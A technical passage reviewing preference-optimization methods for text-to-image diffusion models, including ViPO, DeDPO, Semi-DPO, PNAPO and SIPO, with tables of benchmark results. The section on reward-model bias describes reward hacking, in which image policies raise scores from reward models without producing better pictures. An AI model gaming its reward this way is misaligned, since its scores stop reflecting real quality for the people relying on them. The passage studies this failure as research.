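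An advantage of using a vision-language model as the judge is that a team can give it written criteria, such as ignoring beauty and counting the dogs in each image. When a Pick-a-Pic user chooses an image, the reasons are unknown.

### ViPO-Image-1M

ViPO-Image-1M, which also takes most of its labels from vision-language models, has 200,000 pairs in each of five categories, all at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Li, Wu and colleagues built each category differently:

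| Category | Images in a pair | What sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Two from Seedream 3.0, one of them made from an altered prompt | The image from the original prompt wins |
| Text in images | Qwen-Image, HiDream-I1, Seedream 3.0 or FLUX.1-dev | Text-recognition software, then one vision-language model |
| People | Seedream 3.0 against one of many other sources | One vision-language model |
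| Composition | Seedream 3.0 against Qwen-Image, HiDream or Midjourney | Majority of three vision-language models |
| Aesthetics | Seedream 3.0 against an existing synthetic picture | Majority of three vision-language models |

For the first category, a vision-language model describes a real picture and another changes one to three details of the description, such as the season, the number of objects or someone's clothing. The rejected image can be just as attractive as the preferred one but show, for example, the wrong season. Using the same generator for both images also keeps differences in general quality from affecting the label.

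In the text category, software reads the words in both images. If only one image has the right spelling, that image wins. If both or neither do, a vision-language model compares the lettering and its placement.

To test the labels, Li, Wu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge 40 image pairs from each category. The machine labels matched the majority on 84.0% of the pairs, while individual people matched it on 74.9%. The machine labels did best on aesthetics (95.0%) and on the match with the prompt (92.5%), so the other three categories averaged 77.5%.

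With 200 pairs, the 84.0% has a margin of error of about five points. The paper also gives two figures, defined in nearly the same way, for the raters' average agreement with the majority. One is 87.2%, over images and videos together, and the other is 74.7%, in the comparison with the machine labels. If the higher figure is used, people beat the machine labels. If the lower one is used, the machine labels match the majority more often than people do, but that doesn't show they are right about a picture more often. The paper calls for a larger human study and warns that the labels may contain the judges' biases.

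### The gains from SFT and from DPO

Every main model trained on ViPO gets SFT on the preferred images first, then DPO on the pairs. The second stage is labeled Poly-DPO in the paper's tables, but it is plain DPO because the extra term is set to zero. In each row below, only the second step, from SFT to DPO, is therefore a gain from the comparisons.

| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
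|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, GenEval (%) | 56 | 57 | 63 |
| SD3.5-Medium, GenEval (%) | 69 | 80 | 83 |
| SD3.5-Medium, DPG-Bench | 84.2 | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| SD3.5-Medium, correct words in images (%) | 43.8 | 58.9 | 70.0 |
| SD3.5-Medium, correctly drawn people (%) | 73.3 | 77.5 | 85.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval (%) | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DPG-Bench | 83.8 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, correct words in images (%) | 48.8 | 21.3 | 68.6 |

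SFT accounts for 11 of the 14 points that SD3.5-Medium gains on GenEval, so most of that improvement comes from imitating good images. DPO contributes more to drawing people and handling long prompts. SFT makes FLUX.1-dev much worse at rendering text, but DPO then makes it better than it was before SFT.

Most of DPO's 3.5-point gain on the long prompts of DPG-Bench makes up for an earlier drop during SFT. SD3.5-Medium scored 86.8 after 1,000 steps of SFT, but had fallen back to 84.2 by step 4,000, where DPO began.

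An experiment on SD1.5 better separates the effects of SFT and DPO. On 1,200 prompts, the original model had an ImageReward score of 0.18. DPO alone on the ViPO pairs raised it to 0.64, SFT alone to 0.84, and both together to 1.02. By that score, SFT would be the better choice on this dataset for a team using only one of them.

The same experiment can be roughly compared with training on human pairs, because its 1,200 prompts come from four prompt sets on which Li, Wu and colleagues also tested models trained on Pick-a-Pic v2. Averaged over those sets, Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic raised SD1.5's ImageReward by 0.22, less than half of the 0.46 gain from ViPO. Poly-DPO on Pick-a-Pic raised it by 0.59. By this measure, switching to the Poly-DPO loss on human pairs helped more than switching to ViPO's pairs with the ordinary loss, though the training settings also differed.

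After SFT on ViPO, changing Poly-DPO's $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 made no significant difference for SD1.5 or SDXL. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that good data makes a special loss unnecessary, though the SFT stage may partly explain this result.

They also ran the DPO stage on one category at a time. The pairs with altered prompts were the only category in which no machine judge compared the images. These pairs gave SD3.5-Medium its best score for following prompts, 88.6 on DPG-Bench, which was higher than with all five categories together. They also raised the share of words rendered correctly in images to 66.8%, compared with 63.4% for the text category. The aesthetics pairs lowered that share from 58.9% to 56.7%.

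Licences prevent the release of Seedream's images, so other researchers will mostly work with an open version of the dataset. In this version, FLUX.2-dev replaces Seedream, and three vision-language models vote on every pair. SD3.5-Medium does about as well with the open version as with the original, reaching 81% on GenEval and 89.9 on DPG-Bench. FLUX.1-dev gets only 51.3% of words right after both training stages, barely more than before training.

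### Labels that carry a reward model's taste

A reward model favours the same image qualities across prompts, and training on its labels teaches the policy to favour them too. Yuan and colleagues measured this by changing only the labeller. For each masked picture, they generated 16 candidates with the model to be trained and paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest. They repeated this with each of nine reward models. GPT-4, which had agreed with people on 86% of test pairs, slightly more often than any reward model checked, scored the results from 0 to 100.

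| Source of the labels | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank over nine reward models | 82.2 | 84.6 |

A reward model can be a good labeller for one diffusion model and a poor one for another. Training on HPSv2's labels made images brighter, busier and more colourful than training on PickScore's did. This helped FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are rather plain, but it made BrushNet's already vivid images garish.

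Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the human preference data used to train the two reward models. They had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In HPDv2, the preferred images scored 4.1 points higher than the rejected ones for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition. In Pick-a-Pic, the gaps were −0.2 for colour and 0.2 for composition. The Pick-a-Pic result also counts against the earlier idea that its labels mainly teach a model to make vivid images.

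The bias becomes a bigger problem with more data. As Yuan and colleagues increased the number of candidates or training examples, training on HPSv2's labels kept raising scores from public reward models, but scores from GPT-4 eventually fell sharply. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets higher scores without making better images.

Reward hacking is best known from reinforcement learning, where the policy gets a score for each new image and can keep finding weaknesses in the scorer. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows that this still happens with the newer HPSv3, giving an example of a high-scoring image that doesn't match details of its prompt. In DPO on fixed pairs, the policy can't search for weaknesses this way, but choosing the best and worst of many candidates does part of that search before training. With more candidates, it is more likely that the top one ranks first because of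 a flaw in the scorer.

Many scorers are poor at detecting damaged anatomy and objects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs in which one image had a visible defect, such as an extra limb or a bent tennis racket, and the other had none. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of the pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%. ImageReward reached 68%, counting ties as half. If HPS labelled these pairs, it would mark the defective image as preferred in almost half of them.

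Machine labels may also make a model's pictures more alike. Pick-a-Pic's labels reflect the varied preferences of thousands of users, while a fixed set of reward models applies the same criteria to every prompt. ViPO's images add to this effect because Seedream generates one image in every pair in three categories. If Seedream's images usually win, the policy can lower its loss by imitating their style. The main judge in those categories, Seed-VL 1.5, might also favor that style, since ByteDance developed both models. An average quality score wouldn't reveal such a loss of variety.

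### How far several reward models help

Training on labels from a single labeller can improve a model on one quality at the expense of another. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SDXL with DPO on labels from an aesthetic model, which scores images without using the prompt. The trained model beat the original in 81.8% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 46.4% on how well the image matched the prompt.

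Averaging over several labellers reduces this risk. In the inpainting experiment, the average over nine reward models came close to the best source of labels for both policies, though it was not the best for either. This helps a team that doesn't know in advance which reward model suits its generator. The average rank also picks the same winners as the share of comparisons won, which Syn-Pic uses, so the finding is directly relevant to Syn-Pic's method.

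For SDXL, ranking pairs with five reward models instead of HPSv2.1 alone raised the DSG score by only 0.8 points and slightly lowered visual quality. VQAScore barely changed, even though it was now one of the models used to rank the pairs.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. If half of the variance in each model's error is common to all the models, averaging five of them reduces the total variance from 1 to $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.5. Many reward models build on CLIP and learned from similar human data, so the shared part may well be large. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector in reinforcement learning, and the images were still oversaturated and had defects.

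The choice of models in the group therefore matters. When Yuan and colleagues removed VQAScore, the least useful of their nine models, GPT-4's score rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 89.0 for FLUX.1 Fill. A different loss, which sets the target margin from the share of comparisons won, brought similar gains. They conclude that the simple average still allows some reward hacking.

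Lee and colleagues choose pairs differently, taking preferred images from those that no other image beats on every score and rejected images from the opposite end. In the Syn-Pic example, all five reward models rank only one pair the same way, C over D, so D is the natural rejected image. This method avoids deciding how much beauty makes up for a missing object, but it can't catch a defect that none of the scores reflect.

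Another approach is to correct known biases directly. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of images while training its reward model, so that the model relies less on these properties. It also subtracts a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking already observed. Someone has to notice a problem before it can be penalized, so this method still needs some of the human work that the process was meant to avoid.

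## Combining human labels with machine labels

A team can use even a small set of human labels to find where a machine labeller goes wrong. Suppose the team already has its images and can pay people to judge a quarter of the pairs carefully, while a vision-language model labels the rest. If the team trained on all the labels together, the diffusion model would learn some of the vision-language model's bias. *DeDPO* uses the human-labelled quarter to estimate that bias and subtract it from the loss.

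### DPO as classification

Take the two images of a pair in any order. Set $z = 1$ if people prefer the second image and $z = 0$ if they prefer the first. Let $p$ be the policy's probability that the second image is better, computed from the Diffusion-DPO margin. The loss for the pair is then the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier:

$$\ell(p,z) = -z\log p - (1-z)\log(1-p)$$

With $z = 1$ this is $-\log p$, the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The loss is linear in the label $z$, which makes it easy to add and subtract losses that use different labels for one pair.

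Pooling uses the loss $\ell(p,z)$ for pairs with a human label $z$ and $\ell(p,\hat z)$ for the rest, where $\hat z$ is the machine's label. If the machine's labels differ from people's on average, the policy that minimises the pooled loss is the wrong one. Adding more machine-labelled pairs doesn't help, because they contain the same errors.

DeDPO corrects this with a loss from image classification, which Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, had adapted from statistical methods for missing data:

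$$L = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{average}}\; \ell(p,\hat z) \;+\; \underset{\text{human-labelled pairs}}{\text{average}} \big[\ell(p,z) - \ell(p,\hat z)\big]$$

The first average uses machine labels for every pair, including those that people judged. The second is the average change in the loss when a human label replaces the machine's. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the second average also estimates the change human labels would make on the other pairs. The expected value of $L$ is therefore the loss on human labels, however inaccurate the machine labels are.

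### A labeller that is wrong a quarter of the time

In a hypothetical set of 400 pairs, each pair has one vivid image and one that follows the prompt more faithfully. People judge 100 of the pairs and prefer the faithful image in 80. The machine labeller's choices differ from people's on 25% of the pairs, always in favour of the vivid image, so it picks the faithful one in 55 of the 100 judged pairs and 165 of the other 300. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the policy can't distinguish between these pairs and so learns one probability for all of them.

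| Labels | Share favouring the faithful image | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 1.39 |
| Machine | 55% | 0.20 |
| Pooled: 80 + 165 of 400 | 61% | 0.46 |
| Corrected: 55% + (80% − 55%) | 80% | 1.39 |

Pooling removes about two-thirds of the margin. If the labeller's mistakes were random instead of always favouring the vivid image, the pooled share would be 69%, which is still too low.

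The corrected loss can also be written with a single target for each pair. For unlabelled pairs the target is $\hat z$, and for human-labelled pairs it is

$$w = \hat z + \frac{N}{n}\,(z - \hat z)$$

where $N$ is the number of all pairs and $n$ the number with human labels. The factor $N/n$ is 4 here. Each of the 25 judged pairs that the machine got wrong has a target of 4, as if it also stood for three similar mistakes among the unjudged pairs. The targets add up to $165 + 55 + 25 \times 4 = 320$, or 80% of 400.

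A pair with a target of 4 has a gradient weight of 3.5 at the start of training, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary pair, and the weight never falls below 3. A network that can recognise these pairs individually will therefore keep pushing the scores of the two images in each pair apart. Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the corrected loss directly could make training unstable, so they phased in the correction.

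Machine labels also may not make the estimate more precise, even after their bias is removed. With the 100 human labels alone, the estimated share has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Adding this labeller's labels and the correction raises it slightly, to 4.2. A labeller that was wrong on 10% of pairs would reduce it to 3.3, and a perfect one to 2.0.

### The convergence result

The convergence theorem in *DeDPO* bounds the squared error between the trained policy's margins and the ideal ones by the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the total number of pairs, and the second grows with the fourth power of the labeller's error. If the labeller's probabilities are off by 0.1, the second term is on the order of 0.0001, so a mediocre labeller can be good enough.

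The fourth power helps only when the errors are small. A labeller that answers yes or no and is wrong on a fifth of the pairs has an error of 1 on each of those pairs, which the fourth power doesn't reduce. But the proof gets this term by multiplying the labeller's error by the error in the estimated chance that a pair receives a human label. A team that picks pairs at random for human labelling knows that chance exactly, so the term is zero.

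Machine labels can replace human ones only up to a limit, which is hidden in the bound's constants and so isn't obvious from the first term. The limit is easier to see in the earlier result by Zhu and colleagues. Their error bound shrinks with the total number of examples only if the labeller is perfect. Otherwise it shrinks with the number of human labels.

Both results assume that the labeller wasn't trained on the data used to train the policy. A pretrained vision-language model meets this condition, but a policy that labels its own training pairs does not. As the policy memorizes the human labels, $z - \hat z$ goes to zero on the judged pairs and the correction vanishes, even if its labels on the other pairs are still wrong.

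### Results with 1,250 human labels

The experiments use 5,000 pairs that FiFA selects from Pick-a-Pic v2 and 5,000 pairs from HPDv2. In each set, a quarter of the pairs keep their human labels, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, labels the other 3,750. The table gives PickScore on PartiPrompts.

| Pairs and model | 1,250 human labels only | Human and machine labels, pooled | Human and machine labels, DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
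|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO matches training on four times as many human labels. Pooling gains little on SDXL and hurts results on SD1.5, including lowering the HPSv2 score from 27.76 to 27.39, while DeDPO reaches 27.80. The HPDv2 results are less informative because quadrupling the human labels barely changes the score, so there is almost no gain for machine labels to match.

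In theory, DeDPO can at best match a full set of human labels. Where it scores higher, the cause must be chance or something other than the removal of bias. DeDPO's PickScore had a standard deviation below 0.01 over 15 test runs with different random seeds. But these runs seem to be repeated generations from the same trained models, so they don't show how much the score would vary between training runs.

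Gemini 2.5 Flash, another vision-language model, also compared SDXL images for 200 prompts. On both general preference and visual appeal, it chose the DeDPO model's images in about 57% of comparisons and those of the model trained on all the human labels in about 27%–31%. PickScore shows no difference between these two models, so Gemini's choices may reflect some preferences it shares with Qwen. *DeDPO* reports that when Qwen and people disagreed, Qwen tended to choose images in the requested artistic style, while people tended to choose the more realistic image, even when the prompt specified a painting. The study has no human ratings of these images to show whether people also prefer the DeDPO model's images.

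Changing the labeller gives a better test of the theory. The table again shows PickScores for the Pick-a-Pic pairs, with 1,250 human labels in every row.

| Source of the other labels | Agreement with people | SD1.5, pooled | SD1.5, DeDPO | SDXL, pooled | SDXL, DeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | about 80% | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| CLIP | about 50% | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
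| The policy itself | not reported | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |
| Human labels, 20% reversed at random | 80% | 21.49 | 21.72 | | |

DeDPO beats pooling in every row. The gain is smallest when the policy labels its own pairs, as expected, because the correction vanishes in that case. CLIP agrees with people no more often than chance, so its labels should add nothing, and on SDXL the result with them is 22.57, the same as with human labels alone.

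SD1.5 fits the theory less well. CLIP's labels raise the score from 21.76 to 21.90, while human labels with 20% reversed, which contain far more information, lower it to 21.72. CLIP's labels may help because the extra pairs reduce memorisation. Training draws 128,000 pairs in total, so each pair is repeated about 100 times when there are 1,250 pairs but only 26 times when there are 5,000. But that can't explain why the more accurate labels do worse. Part of the gain on SD1.5 is probably unrelated to label quality.

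With the number of human labels fixed, SD1.5 scored 21.91 with about 3,800 machine labels, 21.96 with 38,800 and 21.89 with 98,800. The bound of Zhu and colleagues would predict this plateau. With pooling, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,800 machine labels, then fell to 21.69. In another series, a quarter of the labels were human throughout, and DeDPO's score didn't rise as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs. The added pairs ranked lower in FiFA's selection, which may have cancelled out the benefit of 20 times as many human labels.

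### Semi-DPO: discarding labels and making new ones

Every pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 already has a human label. Semi-DPO, the method Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, discards most of these labels because of conflicting pairs.

Their argument looks at one quality at a time, such as how well an image matches the prompt. Let $p_a$ be the share of pairs whose preferred image is better in this respect and $p_c$ the share where it is worse. Training on the first kind improves the policy in this respect, and training on the second sets it back. If $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the average strengths of the two kinds of update, the variance of the progress is at least

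$$p_a\,p_c\,(m_a + m_c)^2$$

With shares of 60% and 40% and equal strengths $m$, the average progress per update is $0.2m$, with a standard deviation of at least $0.98m$, so the updates mostly cancel out. However, this analysis treats every trade-off as noise. Someone who accepts a slightly worse match to the prompt for a much more beautiful picture has expressed a real preference, and Semi-DPO loses that information.

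In the first of the method's two stages, PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor score every pair. A pair counts as clean only if all five agree with the human label, which leaves 176,999 of 851,293 pairs (20.79%). *ViPO* reports the same percentage for agreement among the same five scorers. Ming Li and Chen Chen worked on both papers, so the two figures are probably the same count. If so, the *ViPO* figure also includes only pairs where the scorers agree with the human label, and the scorers agree with one another on somewhat more than 20.79% of pairs.

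An ordinary Diffusion-DPO run on the clean pairs produces a first policy, which then relabels the rest. At a given noise level, the policy keeps a pair's original order if the margin is positive and swaps it if the margin is negative. A pair can therefore have one winner at high noise, where overall composition matters most, and another at low noise, where details matter most. The size of the margin serves as the policy's confidence. SAIL also uses the policy to label pairs, but these pairs consist of newly generated images.

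Only confident labels enter the next round of training, alongside the clean pairs. Liu and colleagues divide the timesteps into ten intervals and at first accept the most confident 20% of labels in each. They check the policy on 3,992 clean pairs held back from training. It picks the right winner 72% or 73% of the time at low noise but only 59% at the highest noise. They raise the confidence threshold wherever accuracy is below 70%.

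The ablation on SD1.5 shows how much each stage adds. The scores are for the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and MPS is the only one of the three scorers that was not used in the filter.

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 20.57 | 9.64 |
| Diffusion-DPO, all human labels | 0.30 | 20.95 | 10.14 |
| Clean pairs only | 0.56 | 21.15 | 10.55 |
| One round of relabelling | 0.79 | 21.49 | 11.02 |
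| Two rounds of relabelling | 0.80 | 21.52 | 11.03 |

The filter accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on both ImageReward and MPS. The first round of relabelling adds nearly all the rest, and the second adds almost nothing. Filtering with only CLIP and the aesthetic predictor gave a score of 0.42 on ImageReward, and each additional scorer raised it.

The gain from relabelling is harder to interpret because that round also adds another 4,000 training steps. The published ablations vary the number of rounds and scorers, but they don't include a run that uses the extra steps to train on clean pairs alone, or one that keeps the human labels on the pairs the policy relabelled. Either run would show whether the new labels themselves help.

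Semi-DPO raised SD1.5's GenEval score from 42.3% to 47.3%, less than the 49.9% that Poly-DPO reached on the same dataset by changing only the loss. On SDXL, Semi-DPO has a higher ImageReward score than the released Diffusion-DPO model for the Pick-a-Pic prompts (1.06 against 0.95) but a lower one for PartiPrompts (0.98 against 1.05), and its PickScore is lower on two of the three prompt sets. The filter reduces computation, since training on the clean pairs plus one round of relabelling takes 132 GPU hours, compared with 192 for Diffusion-DPO.

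### When each method fails

DeDPO depends on the human-labelled pairs being typical of the rest. Suppose the people in the earlier example had judged only easy pairs, on which the labeller is wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%. The correction would then be 5 points, and the policy would learn a share of about 60% instead of 80%. For such cases, Zhu and colleagues give a version of the loss that puts more weight on the kinds of pair that are rare in the labelled set, but weighting cannot correct for kinds that people never judged. *DeDPO* reports little benefit from such weights and recommends choosing the pairs for human labelling at random.

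Semi-DPO's clean set would be a particularly bad labelled set for DeDPO. If the labeller were PickScore, it would agree with the human label on every clean pair, because the filter requires this agreement. The correction would then be zero, and the policy would learn all of PickScore's errors on the other pairs.

Semi-DPO instead assumes that what a policy learns from pairs without conflicts ("clean" pairs) will also help it judge pairs with conflicts. This can easily fail, because a policy can rank the images in clean pairs correctly by beauty alone, the same shortcut that the strictest agreement filter encouraged in a reward model. It would then confidently label the more beautiful image as the winner in conflicting pairs, and training on those labels would make it more confident. Neither safeguard in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* would stop this, because the confidence threshold removes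 only low-confidence labels, and ranking by beauty already gives the right answer on the clean pairs.

The problem can't show up in the reported accuracy figures either, because they come from clean pairs. A team could check for it by having several people judge a few hundred randomly chosen conflicting pairs and comparing their choices with the policy's labels. If the policy had never trained on those pairs, the team could also use the same judgments for DeDPO's correction.

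## When the pairs come from other or older models

Semi-DPO relabels old pairs but keeps their images. Pick-a-Pic's images come from generators that were current in early 2023. A newer model would rarely produce similar images, though in theory this shouldn't matter.

### Why the source should not matter

If 80% of judges prefer image A to image B for the same prompt, the average loss on this pair is lowest when the policy's margin is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If the pair appears ten times as often in the dataset, its share of the total loss grows, but the best margin is still 1.39. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately can reach the best margin on all of them at once.

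With unlimited labels for every pair of possible images, the margins would determine each image's implicit reward up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. They would also determine the policy, because its probabilities must add up to 1. It therefore wouldn't matter whether the images were photographs or came from the policy or an older model.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) analyses this infinite-data case for language models and questions whether any fixed dataset covers enough of the possible outputs for the strongest models. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 16 images per prompt, out of a practically unlimited number of possible images. The loss constrains the model only on those images and, through generalisation, on similar ones. The model's outputs also drift away from the images in the pairs during training.

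*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage with a number $C$ when the reference model produces the pairs. No policy may give any output more than $C$ times the probability the reference model gives it. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's outputs, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

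This guarantee is of little use for images. A policy that always draws the same picture gives it a probability of 1, so with $N$ possible pictures, $C$ is at least $N$. Song and colleagues also argue that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the implicit reward is exact for every possible output. Training can at best make it accurate on average over outputs like those in the data.

### Three kinds of picture

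Suppose that for the prompt "a red bicycle" a generator can produce an intact bicycle (A), a bicycle with a bent wheel (B) or a red wall with no bicycle (C). The reference model produces A and B each 40% of the time and C 20% of the time. People compare only A with B, and 80% prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy produces A four times as often as B, regardless of how often it produces C.

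| Policy | A | B | C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| C stays the same | 64% | 16% | 20% | 0.50 |
| C disappears | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.50 |
| C takes over | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.50 |

The pairs aren't enough to determine which of the last three policies is best, because that depends on how much people like C. If they like it as little as B, the best policy draws A, B and C 73%, 18% and 9% of the time. If they like it as much as A, the shares are 57%, 14% and 29%. Adding comparisons of A with C would identify the best policy, even if they made up only 1% of a very large dataset.

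*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme version in which the reference model never produces C. A policy that produces C 90% of the time can still have the lowest possible DPO loss. RLHF rules out this policy because its penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, and the penalty for producing C would be infinite.

DPO can fail even when the data covers the best output well. In a simulation from *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the best action is the most common one in the data, but DPO still fails because the data covers other actions too poorly.

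### What the network fills in

The loss permits the policy that mostly draws red walls, but training won't necessarily produce it. Training starts from the reference model and adjusts parameters that affect all pictures at once, so the probability of C depends partly on what C has in common with A and B.

Song and colleagues tested DPO with 100 possible outputs, each described by 16 numbers, and pairs that covered only 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best output, which was not in any pair, while the preferred outputs in the pairs became less likely. They then removed these numbers, so that DPO could not apply what it learned about one output to another. DPO now raised the average probability of the unseen outputs regardless of their quality. In a similar test by Xu and colleagues, with eight possible responses per prompt, the probability of one unseen response rose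 from 0.11 to 0.23.

Fu and colleagues found that training with Diffusion-DPO can make a model worse at denoising both images in a pair. The model may then be moving toward better pictures that aren't in the data, or toward worse ones, and the loss would be the same. Sharpness and lighting probably carry over from one subject to another, but a model is less likely to learn how many legs a horse has from pairs without horses.

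### Noise that the generator never started from

Diffusion models have a further problem, even when the policy made both images. A model generates an image by starting from a particular sample of noise and passing through a series of partly denoised states. Diffusion-DPO has only the finished image, so it approximates those states by mixing in fresh noise. At high noise levels, the mixture is mostly fresh noise, and the policy would usually generate a different image from it, but training still gives this state the stored image's label. If another model made the image, the policy may never pass through a similar state.

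Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, reduce this gap by saving the starting noise with each image. Their method, PNAPO, is for rectified-flow models, which follow a nearly straight path from noise to image. With the finished image $x_0$ and its own starting noise $x_T$, the state at time $t$ (from 0 to 1) is approximately

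$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_T$$

and the network's target is the velocity $x_T - x_0$. Suppose one value in the image started at −1 and ended at 2. Halfway along the path it is 0.5, with a target of −3. If Diffusion-DPO drew a fresh noise value of 1, it would train on 1.5 with a target of −1.

Lu and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated two images for each with the model they were about to train. The image with the higher HPSv2.1 score was the winner. PNAPO also adjusts $\beta$ during training, making it smaller for pairs with a small score gap and gradually halving it for all pairs. The table shows the two changes separately for FLUX.1-dev.

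| Training of FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 |
| With stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 | 1.201 |
| With changing $\beta$ | 23.00 | 30.96 | 1.197 |
| With both (PNAPO) | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 |

Stored noise helps more than the changing $\beta$, and combining them improves results by more than the sum of their separate gains. On GenEval, PNAPO raised FLUX.1-dev from 65% to 69% and SD3-Medium from 68% to 73%, while Diffusion-DPO added one point to each. PNAPO also needed a twelfth of the GPU time, 35 hours instead of 422 for FLUX.1-dev.

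All the pairs consist of the model's own images, so these results measure the effect of the path, not the image source. PNAPO also can't repair most existing datasets. Pick-a-Pic stores only finished images, and a photograph has no starting noise. Noise saved from another generator probably wouldn't help much, since the policy would turn it into a different picture. Some earlier methods instead estimate the noise by running the sampling process backwards from the finished image.

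### Images from stronger models

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SIPO*, tested training on images far better than the policy could generate. They trained SD1.5 on a human preference dataset from Rapidata, with 700,000 images from stronger generators such as FLUX and DALL·E 3. With ordinary Diffusion-DPO, training was unstable and the model scored lower on the HPSv2 benchmark than the original SD1.5.

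But a large gap doesn't always do harm. The images in the *ViPO* pairs are also far beyond what SD1.5 can generate, yet training SD1.5 on them with Diffusion-DPO raised its ImageReward score from 0.18 to 0.64.

One possible reason is how the two datasets pair their images. Diffusion-DPO subtracts the rejected image's SFT gradient from the preferred one's, so if both images come from FLUX, much of what they share, such as realistic skin, cancels out. The remaining difference may be a detail that SD1.5 can't draw. If the preferred image comes from a stronger generator than the rejected one, the difference between the generators remains, and the model learns from the preferred image much as it would in SFT. In three of the five *ViPO* categories, Seedream makes one image and a different generator usually makes the other.

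The training settings may also explain the failure. Yang and colleagues list a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, nearly 500 times the rate that Kang and colleagues used for SD1.5. When Kang and colleagues raised their learning rate fivefold, the average win rate over the base model fell from 69% to 24%.

SFT is a rough test of whether a dataset's images can improve a particular model. By that test, Pick-a-Pic's preferred images are useful examples for SD1.5 but not for SDXL.

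Research on language models gives reasons both for and against using pairs from other models. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO has no direct way to make a high-quality response more likely if the pairs don't contain it, which is a reason to include responses from stronger models. In *3D-Properties* (2024), however, a model learned mathematics best from pairs in which it had written both answers. It did worse when the preferred answers were the dataset's own solutions and an older model had written the rejected ones. Good examples can therefore be less useful than the model's own mistakes, at least when the model can already solve some of the problems.

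### Weighting the old pairs

The standard statistical correction for data from the wrong source is importance weighting. If pictures of a certain kind make up 10% of the pairs but 30% of the policy's output, each one counts three times. This requires the probability of each picture under the policy, which a diffusion model can't compute cheaply. *SIPO* therefore compares probabilities at a single denoising step:

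$$w(t) = \frac{\text{density under the policy}}{\text{density under the artificial noising process}}$$

Both are probability densities of the next, slightly cleaner state. The density under the noising process is easy to calculate because the finished image is known. On Pick-a-Pic, the weight fell below 0.9 only at timesteps up to about 63 out of 1,000, where the image is nearly clean.

Yang and colleagues use the weight in two ways. A simple version, DPO-C&M, limits the weight to a narrow range around 1 and multiplies the loss by it, which reduces the influence of those nearly clean steps. The full method multiplies the margin by the inverse of the weight, again within a narrow range. They get the inverse because they put the weight into the RLHF objective before solving for the reward. The table shows results for SD1.5 trained on Pick-a-Pic.

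| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.73 | 0.234 | 0.170 | 5.34 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 20.97 | 0.266 | 0.299 | 5.59 |
| DPO-C&M | 21.57 | 0.274 | 0.302 | 5.78 |
| *SIPO* | 21.68 | 0.278 | 0.305 | 5.81 |

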